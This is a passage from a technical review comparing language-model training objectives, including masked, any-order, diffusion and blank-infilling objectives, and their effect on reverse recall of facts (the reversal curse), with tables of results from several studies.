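| Tokens in the name | Fixed rate (15%) | Uniform rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.0060 |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 0.0020 |
| 4 | 0.00022 | 0.00079 |
| 5 | 0.000034 | 0.00036 |

For one-token names, fixed-rate masking produces the useful pattern almost three times as often as uniform-rate masking. The two produce it similarly often for three-token names, and for five-token names uniform-rate masking produces it more than ten times as often. The pattern is most likely when the masking rate equals the name's share of the tokens, $k/(k+m)$. For a five-token name and a five-token description, that rate is 50%, compared with BERT's 15%.

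With a longer description of 20 tokens and a five-token name, the best masking rate is 20%, and fixed-rate masking produces the pattern about four times as often as uniform-rate masking. Uniform-rate masking produces it more often only when the name reaches eight tokens. This case may matter less than it seems, because a model can often identify someone from part of a long description, so an imperfect pattern can still be useful.

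The table also leaves out the loss weights. If both objectives divide the loss by the masking rate, each row takes the values of the row above it, and uniform-rate masking overtakes fixed-rate masking at four tokens instead of three. A random rate therefore has an advantage for long names with short descriptions, but this can't explain a failure of fixed-rate masking on names of one or two tokens.

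### Asking for a token without showing it

An ordinary left-to-right model always predicts the next position, so its input doesn't need to specify which position to predict. In a random order, the model might have only "married" as context and have to predict either the word before it or the word after it. Yang and colleagues show that a standard transformer would give the same probabilities in both cases, because nothing in its input identifies the target. The input therefore has to include the target's position, but not the token there.

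The first position must not contain any information about "Ann" when the model predicts Ann, but it must contain that information when the model goes on to predict "married" from Ann. XLNet solves this by keeping two representations of each position. The content representation includes the token. The query representation, which the model uses to make the prediction, has access to its own position but not its own token. It starts from a learned vector that is the same for every position and gathers information from the content of tokens earlier in the prediction order. Both representations use the same weights, and the query representation is no longer needed after pretraining. *A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning* (2019) describes XLNet's training as masked language modelling in which random limits on attention replace the mask token.

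Uniform-rate masking can use a simpler design, in which a mask token sits at each hidden position and carries its position signal. The model doesn't need a second representation because hidden tokens never serve as context for one another within an example. Kitouni and colleagues used a design closer to XLNet's. One half of the network reads the visible tokens, the other half receives the same learned vector at every position, and neither half attends to hidden tokens. Their model is trained on all masking patterns but writes its answers from left to right.

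XLNet predicts only the last tokens in each order, about one in six for the largest model, because Yang and colleagues found in early experiments that it learned slowly with the full permutation objective. These tokens are the easiest to predict because they have the most context. The remaining tokens serve only as context, so the model is almost never trained to predict tokens when most of the text is hidden. In this respect, XLNet is much closer to BERT than its objective suggests.

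Kitouni and colleagues argue that this shortcut could limit what the model learns about facts, since nobody knows in advance which tokens make up a name. XLNet chooses its targets in runs of one to five neighbouring tokens, so a run can cover the whole of a short name, which independent masking at 15% rarely does. The objection therefore applies mainly to names longer than a run.

### Any-order training in a decoder-only model

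*Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (Xue, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows that decoder-only models, which include most large language models, can also be trained this way. Its model, AO-GPT, reads the tokens in shuffled order, each with its original position and the position of the next target. The attention is still causal, but "earlier" now means earlier in the order of prediction. The model can therefore use "Bob" to predict "Ann" even though "Bob" comes later in the sentence.

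AO-GPT builds on the earlier σ-GPT, which adds the target position once, at the input. Xue and colleagues suspected this was not enough. In "She put the _ in the _", for example, the first gap needs something movable and the second needs a container. They used the target position to adjust the calculations in every layer, which improved learning throughout training. Adding the position again at every layer helped only early in training.

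They also averaged the model's weights over training and used left-to-right order for 10% of the examples. With all three changes, a model of about 350 million parameters reached a left-to-right perplexity of 31.5 on Wikipedia text, compared with 44.8 for σ-GPT and 31.8 for GPT-2. On LAMBADA, a set of story passages, it did worse than GPT-2 (42.4 against 35.7).

The task is harder for a decoder-only model than for an encoder. An encoder makes the same prediction regardless of the order in which it receives the context, so for $n$ tokens it has $n\cdot2^{n-1}$ different predictions to learn. A decoder-only model is sensitive to that order, so it has about $e\cdot n!$ predictions to learn (with $e\approx2.718$). For ten tokens, this is 5,120 predictions for the encoder and nearly 9.9 million for the decoder-only model.

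When predicting in random orders, AO-GPT had a perplexity of 33.7 on the Wikipedia text, against 31.0 for SEDD, an encoder-based masked diffusion model. When Xue and colleagues averaged AO-GPT's predictions over 64 shufflings of the same context, its perplexity fell to 30.2. On LAMBADA, the same averaging removed most of the gap. This is good evidence that sensitivity to context order causes the deficit, though averaging over 64 runs is too slow for everyday use. But AO-GPT generates text about 25 times as fast as SEDD because it can reuse earlier calculations.

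All of these results are about perplexity and speed. Xue and colleagues did not test recall of facts, so their work shows that a decoder-only model can learn to predict in any order, but not that it can then answer reverse queries.

### Why it is harder to learn

*Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that masked diffusion models, which use any-order training, need about 16 times as much computation as left-to-right models to reach the same loss. A perfect model would have the same loss under either objective, so the extra computation is needed because the any-order objective is harder to learn.

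The number of predictions is an obvious possible reason why any-order training is harder. For a 20-token text, left-to-right training involves 20 prediction problems and any-order training about 10.5 million. Kim and colleagues also prove that some of the extra problems can be intractable. One of their examples amounts to a text that first assigns random colours to points and then states, for pairs of points, whether their colours differ. Left-to-right prediction is easy here, because the colours are random and the statements follow from them. In a random order, the model may have to work out the colours from an incomplete list of statements. If a conjecture from statistical physics is true, no efficient algorithm can do this at some masking rates.

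That proof shows that an any-order model may spend part of its training on problems it could never solve. It doesn't show that reversing a fact is hard in the same way, since a model only needs to look up a stored pair to get from Bob to Ann.

Hong and colleagues compared three kinds of model on news text in 128-token sequences. One learned from left to right, one learned a single fixed random order, and one learned a new random order each time. The left-to-right model did far better than the other two. The any-order model was slightly slower at first than the fixed-random-order model but eventually caught up with it. If the number of orders were the main obstacle for ordinary text, a single random order should have been much easier to learn than constantly changing ones, so the main obstacle must be something else.

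Hong and colleagues attribute the slower learning with random orders to locality, meaning that a word depends mostly on its neighbours. Left-to-right training always provides the words just before the target, whereas a random order often provides distant ones. Xue and colleagues' results support this explanation. When they shuffled tokens only within small blocks and kept the blocks in order, the model learned faster than with a fully random order but more slowly than with left-to-right order. Kim and colleagues likewise found that fixed orders closer to left-to-right were easier to learn.

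Because predictions depend mostly on nearby tokens, training is inefficient when either all the tokens or only one is hidden. When every token is hidden, the best possible prediction is based on how common each word is. The model of Hong and colleagues had learned this after 10,000 of its 1 million training steps, and it learned nothing more from fully hidden examples after that. When only one token is hidden, most of the visible text is too far away to affect the prediction. Hong and colleagues added up the weight updates from 32 versions of a text, each with one token hidden, and compared the sum with the update from a single version with all 32 tokens hidden. The two pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.976, where 1 means the same direction), so one pass could replace 32.

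This slow learning mainly affects reverse queries. Kitouni and colleagues trained a model with uniform-rate masking on invented biographies, then asked it for a person's name given their date of birth. Reverse accuracy was still rising after 20,000 steps, long after forward accuracy had levelled off. The researchers suggest that the right pattern of hidden tokens may rarely come up in training, which is consistent with the small probabilities in the table above. Anyone who stops training when forward accuracy is perfect could wrongly conclude that the objective does not help with reversal.

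### Reducing the cost

If very low and very high masking rates are both wasteful, it makes sense to train mostly on rates in between. Hong and colleagues drew the masking rate from a bell curve centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and dropped the $1/t$ weight. They prove that these changes don't affect which model is optimal if the network has unlimited capacity. Their method reached the final loss of standard training 1.8 to 3.9 times faster, depending on the dataset. Training was no faster when they gave mid-range examples more weight without showing them more often.

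Their tests measured text prediction and general benchmarks, so the effect on reverse queries is unknown. By the earlier calculation, a rate of exactly 50% hides all of a five-token name while leaving a five-token description fully visible about once in 1,000 examples, nearly three times as often as uniform-rate masking. With a 20-token description, however, this pattern is more than 20 times rarer than with uniform-rate masking. Concentrating on middle rates could therefore help with briefly stated facts but hurt with facts in long sentences.

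*Stop Training for the Worst* (Kim, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) uses the model itself to choose which tokens to hide during training. A masked diffusion model usually fills in the positions it is most confident about first, so only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns of hidden tokens occur when it generates text. The method starts with a fully hidden text, has the current model choose which positions to fill in, and reveals the correct tokens there. Each stage becomes a training example. Because the choice depends only on tokens already revealed, it doesn't change the correct prediction for each pattern. In a 125-million-parameter model trained on mathematics problems, this made pretraining about 2.3 times faster, and 4 times faster when training started from a left-to-right model. The method would help with reversal if the model tended to fill in names last, but could do harm if it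 tended to fill them in early.

Large masked diffusion models already commonly start from a trained left-to-right model. A model can also be trained on both objectives together. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) found that a single unmodified transformer could combine the fast learning of left-to-right training with masked diffusion's resistance to overfitting on repeated data. This resistance could help when fine-tuning on facts, which usually come in small sets that the model sees many times. Xue and colleagues found that making 10% of the training examples left-to-right even improved predictions in random orders, but larger shares made those predictions worse.

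## What tests of any-order training found

In small controlled tests, models trained in any order can answer reverse queries on which left-to-right models score zero. The advantage is much smaller when the facts come from ordinary prose. Large masked diffusion models often reverse about half of the facts they learn in a single order. Kitouni and colleagues ran the fullest comparison of training objectives, with tests ranging from meaningless symbols to Wikipedia articles.

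### Keys and values

The simplest test is a lookup task. Each entry pairs a key with a value, and both are short strings of tokens that appear in no other entry. The models train on every pair with the key first, and on questions about some of the pairs. A forward question gives the key and asks for the value, and a reverse question does the opposite. The test uses questions that training left out. This is a mixed test, since the training questions show other pairs in reverse. Kitouni and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent:

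| Training | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 100 | 0 |
| Left-to-right, plus copies with tokens reversed | 100 | 0 |
| Fixed-rate masking, 15% | 21 | 22 |
| Fixed-rate masking, 40% | 17 | 16 |
| Fixed-rate masking, 85% | 27 | 28 |
| Uniform-rate masking | 100 | 100 |
| Permutation training | 100 | 100 |

The researchers also ran half of the training from right to left by changing the attention pattern instead of reversing the tokens. The results were similar.

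Fixed-rate masking may fail at 15% because it rarely hides a whole name, but that explanation isn't plausible at 40%. If the key and the value have two tokens each, as in the paper's example, 40% masking hides the whole key and leaves the whole value visible 5.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% for uniform-rate masking. A mismatch between the masking rates in training and in the test doesn't explain the failure at 40% either, because a question with a hidden two-token answer has about a third of its tokens hidden, which is close to 40%.

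Fixed-rate masking also gave erratic results. With a masking rate of 40%, it scored 17% on the lookup task's forward questions but 77% on the forward questions of a seemingly harder task with three entities. The lookup results are therefore strong evidence that uniform-rate masking works, but weaker evidence about why fixed-rate masking doesn't.

### Over-reversal and planning

A model could get a perfect score on the lookup task by treating every relation as symmetric, which would lead to over-reversal elsewhere. Kitouni and colleagues tested for this with chains of three entities, written "A ⟹ B ⟹ C". Given B, the model has to name the entity after it in the forward question and the entity before it in the reverse question. A model that ignored direction would have no basis for choosing between A and C.

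Uniform-rate masking and permutation training both scored 100% in each direction and never gave the entity from the wrong side. When the researchers instead trained left-to-right and added copies of the chains with the entities in reverse order, the model scored 54% forward and 53% in reverse, and gave the entity from the wrong side 44% of the time. This is probably because a reversed copy looks just like an ordinary statement, so B is followed by C in one text and by A in another. When the researchers put marker tokens around the reversed copies, both scores rose to 100% and the model no longer gave entities from the wrong side.

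This test shows that a model can learn to distinguish a relation's two directions through any-order training when the notation marks the difference and the training questions demonstrate both. The test doesn't include questions with no known answer. For example, a model that has read that Alice likes Bob should say it doesn't know whom Bob likes, but the test doesn't measure whether it would.

Kitouni and colleagues also plotted the models' internal representations of the entities in two dimensions. With uniform-rate masking, the training and test entities formed similar patterns, shifted relative to each other. With left-to-right training, the entities the model had not been trained on in reverse formed separate groups with no obvious symmetry. Such a plot discards most of the information in the representations, so it is weak evidence that the model stores facts independently of direction.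 Coda-Forno and colleagues probed models trained with masking and found little evidence of direction-independent storage.

Another test with symbols, a path-finding puzzle from earlier work by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, involves no stored facts. Several paths lead out from a starting point. The prompt lists the links in a jumbled order, and the model has to write out the path to a given goal. For example, if the links are 2–6, 6–7, 5–1, 4–3, 4–2 and 3–5, the path from 4 to 7 is 4, 2, 6, 7.

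Only the first step is difficult, because every later point has just one link onward. Left-to-right training always shows the model the correct previous point, so the model can predict nearly the whole path by following links, without learning to look ahead to the goal. Left-to-right training scored 50%, the same as guessing the first step. Adding token-reversed copies gave 49%, and uniform-rate masking gave 100%. Training on many orders of prediction therefore seems to help with more than reversing facts.

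### Names from birth dates

The next test uses invented biographies of 10,000 people, with randomly chosen birth dates, birth cities and other details. The model has to give a person's birth date from their full name in the forward query, and their name from their birth date in the reverse query.

Left-to-right training scored 100% forward and 0% in reverse, with or without token-reversed copies. Fixed-rate masking reached at most 8% in either direction. Uniform-rate masking scored 100% forward and 68% in reverse, and permutation training scored 100% and 72%.

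The difference between 68% and 72% probably means little, because the two methods have the same loss on average and reverse accuracy was still rising late in training. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because each person has a unique name but randomly chosen birth dates can coincide, and a shared date doesn't identify one person. Both scores are still well below the perfect reverse scores on the lookup task. The model now has to produce a whole name from one detail in a text that contains several others.

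### Facts from Wikipedia

Kitouni and colleagues built their most realistic test, WikiReversal, from Wikipedia passages with labelled entities and relations. One passage says that Agostino Magliani was a native of Laurino. The forward question is "Where was Agostino Magliani born?", and the reverse question is "Who was born in Laurino?" The researchers kept only relations with at least 500 examples and dropped any question with more than one answer in the data.

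The models trained on all the passages and on 80% of the questions in each direction, and the test used the rest. There were two ways of choosing the test questions. In the usual split, both questions about a fact were either in the training data or in the test, so the model could learn a tested fact only from its passage. In the other split, the researchers chose the forward and reverse test questions separately. The accuracies below are in percent, with the forward score first:

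| Model | Questions split together | Questions split separately |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, 108 million parameters | 14 / 4.3 | 28 / 6.2 |
| Fixed-rate masking (15%), 108 million | 3.4 / 2.7 | 29 / 10 |
| Uniform-rate masking, 109 million | 11 / 7.9 | 66 / 46 |
| Mistral 7B, left-to-right | 21 / 5.2 | 20 / 9.0 |

With the usual split, uniform-rate masking has the best reverse score, but it beats the small left-to-right model by only 3.6 percentage points in reverse and scores 3 points lower than it forward. Fine-tuning on the passages barely changed the reverse accuracy of Mistral, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, so its 5.2% probably comes from pretraining.

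The forward scores are also low, so learning facts from prose at all must account for much of the difficulty. Some questions are ambiguous outside the dataset. "Who holds the title of Grand Ayatollah?" has only one answer in the data, although many people hold that title. A pretrained model such as Mistral might give a different correct answer and get no credit.

The separate split raises uniform-rate masking to 66% on forward questions and 46% on reverse ones because about 80% of the test questions now have a counterpart in the training data, a question about the same fact. For example, the model might be asked who was born in Laurino after training on "Where was Agostino Magliani born?" and its answer. That training example states the fact in a few words, without the passage's other details. If the remaining 20% of test questions are as hard as before, the model must answer about 80% of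 the forward questions with a counterpart correctly, and about 56% of the reverse ones.

So uniform-rate masking can often reverse a real fact when the training data states it briefly, but rarely from a passage alone. Left-to-right training's reverse score rose much less, from 4.3% to 6.2%. Its forward score doubled, which is puzzling because the counterpart of a forward question is a reverse question. A reverse question puts the place before the person, so a left-to-right model shouldn't learn to name the place from it. Perhaps the extra questions help in some other way, such as by teaching the model which details of a passage matter.

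### How fair the comparison is

All the WikiReversal models except Mistral were trained from scratch, so they had to learn both English and the facts from the same passages and questions. Kitouni and colleagues suspect that the task needs larger models. They had no large pretrained model with uniform-rate masking to compare with Mistral, so these results can't show how such a model would do.

The tests also used different networks for different objectives. Left-to-right training used GPT-2, fixed-rate masking used BERT, and uniform-rate masking used a network with separate halves for reading and predicting. The researchers say they also tried this last network with every objective and found consistent results, but they don't give the numbers. The change of network is unlikely to explain the jump from 0% to 100% on the lookup task, but it could more plausibly explain the difference between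 4.3% and 7.9% on WikiReversal.

The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each objective, so it was less of a problem than the length of training, which could have put uniform-rate masking at a disadvantage. On WikiReversal, its accuracy was still improving in both directions after 300,000 steps, so the scores may understate what it can eventually learn. It also learns slowly, since the small models took 1,500 passes through the data to reach those scores, far more than a large model makes through most of its training text.

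### Invented celebrities

Masked diffusion models make it possible to test the same kind of training on a larger scale. *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (2024) fine-tuned one with 1.1 billion parameters on the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues. Each column heading gives the answer required and the direction of the query, and the scores are percentages of exact matches:

| Model | Name, forward | Name, reverse | Description, forward | Description, reverse |
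|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 97 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| T5 (3 billion) | 100 | 0 | 47 | 0 |
| Masked diffusion (1.1 billion) | 97 | 92 | 49 | 37 |

Llama-2, a left-to-right model with 13 billion parameters, also scored 0% when asked for names in reverse. T5 failed every reverse query too, even though its encoder can attend to the whole input in both directions, so bidirectional attention alone was not enough to answer them.

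The diffusion model's 37% on descriptions partly reflects the strict scoring. On BLEU, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, it scored 67 in reverse and 76 forward, while T5 scored 20 in reverse and 87 forward. The paper attributes the diffusion model's lower reverse scores to the reverse questions being less similar to the training sentences.

An extra step during answering raised these figures somewhat. It compared the model's predictions with and without the question, then favoured the words that the question made more likely. Without this step, reverse accuracy was 85% for names and 28% for descriptions, so most of the ability comes from training.

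The comparison doesn't include a left-to-right model with the same size and pretraining. This matters less than usual because much larger left-to-right models scored zero. The facts that appear in both orders gave the diffusion model some examples of reversal, but GPT-3 had the same examples and they didn't help it.

### Lines of Chinese poetry

In *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, the model learned the facts during fine-tuning. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, instead tested what a model had picked up from its original training. They introduced LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. They gave it one line from a famous Chinese poem and asked for either the next line or the previous one. The test had 496 pairs of lines and involved no further training:

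| Line requested | LLaDA 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 48.8% | 75.9% | 82.7% |
| Previous | 42.4% | 38.0% | 34.3% |

A later revision puts LLaDA at 51.8% and 45.6%, which doesn't change the overall picture.

Poems are suitable for testing reversal because their lines nearly always appear in the same order. The left-to-right models' scores of 34% and 38% don't necessarily show that these models can reverse what they learned, since some web pages and exams include questions that quote a line and ask for the one before it.

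LLaDA's gap between the two directions is only 6 points, compared with 48 for GPT-4o and 38 for Qwen2.5, but this is mostly because LLaDA is so much worse than they are at giving the next line. Nie and colleagues overstate the result when they say that LLaDA beats both models by a large margin in reverse. Its 8-point lead over GPT-4o is more convincing than its 4.4-point lead over Qwen2.5, which could easily be chance with 496 pairs.

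The ratio of reverse score to forward score gives a fairer comparison of the models. It is 87% for LLaDA, 50% for Qwen2.5 and 41% for GPT-4o. This suggests that LLaDA knows fewer of the poems but can recall those it knows from either direction. However, the three models had different training data, so the test can't show how much of the difference is due to the training objective.

### Several models on the same facts

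Jeon and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison. They fine-tuned two diffusion models and three left-to-right models on facts in a single order, then tested both directions. One dataset has parents and their children, and another, T-REx, has facts of many kinds. These are the reverse accuracies, in percent, averaged over three training runs:

| Order in training | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | Qwen-3.5 4B |
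|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, then child | 48.3 | 50.0 | 15.9 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Child, then parent | 43.7 | 54.0 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| T-REx facts | 81.5 | 35.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The diffusion models did better in reverse on every row, even though the left-to-right models had mostly learned the forward facts at least as well. Qwen-3.5, for example, scored 99% or 100% forward on all three rows, while LLaDA scored 77% to 92% and Dream 62% to 83%.

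The most informative comparison is between Qwen2.5 and Dream. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dream started as Qwen2.5 and was then trained as a diffusion model on another 0.6 trillion tokens, so the two share most of their training history. After fine-tuning on the same parent-child facts, Dream answered at least half of the reverse queries and Qwen2.5 almost none. The conversion changed both the objective and the attention pattern, so this comparison can't separate their effects. It does show that a model can learn to reverse relations without being trained from scratch.

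On T-REx, however, Dream did much worse than LLaDA. Jeon and colleagues suggest Dream may have kept some left-to-right bias from its earlier training, but they didn't test this.

They included Qwen-3.5 to see whether a model built for reasoning would avoid the failure, and concluded that it doesn't automatically. But they limited every answer to 32 tokens, which left almost no room to reason in writing. GPT-5 nearly closed the gap between direct and reverse questions when it could think first, so the Qwen-3.5 result only shows that the model can't reverse these facts when it has to answer immediately.

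The parent-child pairs are also real people rather than invented ones, so the models may have learned some of the answers before fine-tuning. That could explain Llama's 15.9%, but it is a poor explanation for the diffusion models' advantage, since Qwen-2.5 was trained on nearly all the same text as Dream.

### When diffusion models fail to reverse

*DiffER* reached a more pessimistic conclusion from similar numbers. It trained LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", with random masking, and then on matching questions and answers. The last column gives accuracy after a proposed remedy:

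| Question | Correct answer | LLaDA | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.5% | 28.1% |
| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.9% | 26.3% |
| Who is B's child? | A | 46.7% | 49.8% |

The 46.7% for "Who is B's child?" is close to LLaDA's reverse scores in the tests by Jeon and colleagues. They consider such a score a success because left-to-right models score close to zero, while *DiffER* considers it a failure because the same model scores 92% in the forward direction. Both descriptions are fair, but *DiffER* doesn't compare its results with a left-to-right model's, so it can't show that diffusion models are no better at reversal than left-to-right models.

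Direction also explains only part of the failure. "Whose child is A?" is a forward query, since it gives A and asks for B, yet LLaDA did worse on it than on "Who is B's child?", which is a reverse query. In another run, after training on the question "A is whose child?", the model answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly only 6% of the time, although the two questions mean the same thing. What the model learned was evidently tied to the wording of its training questions.

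LLaDA failed more clearly to reverse the relation between companies and their chief executives. After training on "A's CEO is whom?", it scored 84% on nearly the same question and 78% on "Whose company is A?", so rewording the question did little harm. On the two reverse questions, it scored 0.35% and 0.29%, which is as bad as the usual result for a left-to-right model.

*DiffER* gives three reasons for the failures. The first is that masking can split a name into fragments, as in "Charles Bhermerhorn" for "Charles Schermerhorn". This accounts for 27% of the errors in one analysis. The other two are that the data gives each fact in only one direction and that nothing in it shows how a relation is connected to its inverse.

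Another example suggests a different problem. When asked for Johnny Depp's child, the model answered "Betty Sue Palmer". *DiffER* describes this as an unrelated name, but Palmer was Depp's mother. The model had answered the question it was trained on, "Who is A's parent?", instead of the one it was asked.

The training procedure makes this kind of mistake likely. The model trained for only 3 passes on the statements, in which masking could hide either name, and then for 50 passes on the questions, in which masking hid only the answer. For most of its training, it therefore practised producing B from A and never A from B. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that reverse accuracy fell to zero when masking never hid A. The *DiffER* results are therefore a poor test of any-order training, but a useful warning that ordinary question-and-answer fine-tuning can make a diffusion model one-directional.

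The remedy in *DiffER* has three parts. Masking that hides any token of a name now hides the whole name. The training data also includes 200 of the facts in both orders, and another 200 examples that ask for the inverse relation, such as "A's parent is B. Therefore, A is B's …". Accuracy on the two reverse questions rose by only 1.4 and 3.1 points, though *DiffER* describes the improvement as substantial. Reverse accuracy on the company questions rose to just under 3%. Dream's accuracy on reverse questions about parents rose from 21.3% to 23.7%.

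Even these gains may not show generalization. The 200 facts given in both orders come from the main dataset of 1,513 facts, and the reported percentages suggest that the test covered all 1,513. Memorizing those 200 answers could have raised the score on "Whose parent is B?" by about 10 points, but the score rose by only 1.4.

Testing the parts separately doesn't support the paper's explanation either. *DiffER* says that the added data is the main reason for the improvement and that hiding whole names has little effect on reversal. But accuracy on "Who is B's child?" rose to 48.8% with whole names hidden, 47.8% with facts added in both orders, and 49.2% with examples of inverse relations. These differences are too small to identify a main cause.

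### Other tests from 2026

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the direction of a query from its wording more carefully. They trained small models from scratch on synthetic family facts, such as "A is the father of B". The question "Who is the son of A?" uses the inverse relation but still gives A and asks for B. Left-to-right models answered more than 95% of such questions after seeing enough other families described in both directions. They did far worse when the question gave B and asked for A.

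This supports the view that knowing an inverse relation and recalling a fact in reverse are separate abilities. It may also explain why LLaDA did badly on "Whose child is A?" in *DiffER*, where the basic training had no examples linking the two relations.

When Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained a diffusion model like LLaDA on the same kind of data, its forward and reverse scores were almost the same, with reverse scores about 4% higher on average. They caution that their training procedure for this model was not yet mature. They claim only that the gap is small, which doesn't by itself show that the model recalled many facts.

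Nie, Min and colleagues reported no reversal scores in the paper that introduced iLLaDA, the successor to LLaDA. They trained it on 12 trillion tokens, about five times as many as LLaDA. Its base version slightly outperforms Qwen2.5 7B on average across general, mathematics and coding benchmarks, so it may not share LLaDA's weakness on forward recall. Its fine-tuning hides parts of the question as well as the answer, which gives the model practice in both directions. Repeating the *DiffER* experiment with this kind of fine-tuning would show how much of LLaDA's failure came from hiding only the answers.

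## Training by filling in blanks

Blank infilling removes a run of neighbouring tokens from a text and trains a model to restore them in order, using the text on both sides of the gap. If "Ann" is removed from "Ann married Bob", the model has to produce Ann from Bob, as it does in any-order training. It still generates its answer one token at a time, like an ordinary language model, which makes a direct comparison with left-to-right training easier. When Lv and colleagues compared the two, blank infilling greatly improved reverse recall for training sentences that began with a name, but hardly improved it for those that began with a description.

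### How GLM fills a blank

The version that Lv and colleagues tested comes from the GLM family of models. Du, Qian and colleagues (2021) designed GLM to both analyse text, like BERT, and generate it, like GPT.

Take "Ann Lee married Bob Ray", with one token per word, and suppose the blank falls on "Ann Lee". GLM replaces the whole name with one mask token, which leaves "□ married Bob Ray". Call this damaged text $c$. The missing words go after it in a separate part of the input. Tokens in the damaged text can attend to each other in both directions, but not to the missing words. Each missing word can attend to all of the damaged text and to the missing words before it. The loss for this blank is

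$$-\log p(\text{Ann}\mid c)-\log p(\text{Lee}\mid c,\text{Ann})-\log p(\text{end}\mid c,\text{Ann},\text{Lee}),$$

where "end" is a marker that teaches the model to stop.

BERT would put a mask on each word, as in "□ □ married Bob Ray", and predict the two words independently. The two masks also reveal that the answer has two tokens. At test time the answer's length may be unknown, and BERT would then have to try every possible length. GLM avoids this by giving each missing token two position numbers. One is the position of the mask in the damaged text, and the other is the token's position within the blank, so the model can't tell from the input how long the blank is.

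A longer text can have several blanks, and GLM fills them in random order. If both spouses' names are missing, the model sometimes writes the husband's name first and then has to produce the wife's name from it.

GLM draws the length of each blank from a Poisson distribution with a mean of three tokens and adds blanks until they cover at least 15% of the text. About 62% of blanks are two to four tokens long, and 10% are five. A blank can therefore easily cover a whole name, but it helps with reverse queries only if it falls on A.

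### The same model trained two ways

GLM can also learn by next-token prediction, so Lv and colleagues could fine-tune the same pretrained model with either objective. They used the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues and asked 300 questions in each direction about the name-first facts. These are the percentages of exact matches:

| Model | Fine-tuning | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
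| GLM, 2 billion parameters | Left-to-right | 69.33 | 0.00 |
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | Blank infilling | 72.00 | 88.00 |
| GLM, 10 billion parameters | Left-to-right | 72.00 | 0.00 |
| GLM, 10 billion parameters | Blank infilling | 63.33 | 74.00 |

Reverse scores are higher than forward scores after blank infilling because the reverse answer is a short name and the forward answer is a long description. The larger model's lower reverse score probably doesn't mean much, because the 300 questions cover only 30 people and the 14-point gap could come from about four people.

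This is the best-controlled comparison of objective and architecture in the research on the reversal curse. The two versions of each model have the same size, pretraining and facts, so these can't explain a jump from 0% to 88%. However, the attention pattern changed along with the objective. All versions also trained on 30 other facts stated in both orders, but this didn't help the left-to-right versions.

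GLM was pretrained by blank infilling, yet it failed every reverse query after learning the new facts from left to right. Pretraining with a suitable objective evidently doesn't protect a model from the reversal curse if it learns later facts with an unsuitable one.

### Adapting Llama

Most large language models are decoder-only and are not trained to fill in blanks. Lv and colleagues designed a fine-tuning method for these models, BICO (bidirectional causal language model optimization), and tested it on Llama.

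BICO first has to let each token attend to later ones. Llama represents position by rotating the vectors that it compares during attention, so the attention score between positions $m$ and $n$ depends on the distance $n-m$. With causal attention, this distance is always zero or negative. Simply removing the restriction would produce positive distances that the model has never encountered. BICO therefore treats a token three places later as if it were three places earlier:

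$$\text{score}(m,n)=(W_q x_m)^\top R_{-|m-n|}\,(W_k x_n).$$

Here $x_m$ and $x_n$ are the model's representations at the two positions, $W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned matrices, and $R$ is the rotation for a given distance.

The rest of the method works as follows:

1. Replace each token, with a probability of 15%, by the padding token that normally fills unused space. Llama has no mask token. Other positions can't attend to the padding.
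2. Predict each missing token from the position just before it, which is where Llama makes its predictions in ordinary training. Only missing tokens count towards the loss.
3. On half of the training steps, use ordinary next-token prediction instead.
4. After training, go back to causal attention and generate text from left to right as usual.

Lv and colleagues describe this as similar to GLM's objective, but BICO predicts all the missing tokens at once, each from the same masked text. Its masking steps are therefore closer to BERT's fixed-rate masking than to GLM's blank infilling.

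It nevertheless worked well on name-first facts. Reverse accuracy rose from 0% to 68.33% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0% to 71.67% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Forward accuracy also rose, from 67.33% to 69.67% for the smaller model and from 58.67% to 66.00% for the larger.

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* repeated the experiment with the chat versions of Llama 2 but left out the facts that appear in both orders, making it a forward-only test. On reverse queries, BICO scored 92.1% with the smaller model and 87.9% with the larger one, compared with 0.3% and 2.2% for left-to-right training. These scores measure how many words of the correct answer appear in the response. They are somewhat inflated because they come from the best settings and the best point in training, but they show that the method doesn't need examples of reversed facts in the fine-tuning data.

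### How much the settings matter

Lv and colleagues varied BICO's settings on the 7-billion-parameter Llama and found that the share of training steps using next-token prediction made the most difference. Reverse accuracy was highest, at around 80%, when about a quarter of the steps used it, rather than the default half. Accuracy fell to 0% when every step did. When none did, the model did badly because it had trouble stopping and produced long, loosely related descriptions.

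Using Llama's original position signals for later tokens slowed learning and gave worse results. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's unfamiliarity with the resulting distances. Mirrored distances could also help because they give a B to the right of the gap the same position signal as a B equally far to the left, which is the side where a reverse query puts it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

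The masking rate mattered less. Rates from 15% to 45% gave similar results, while 5% and 55% did worse. Masking runs of neighbouring tokens was no better than masking tokens independently.

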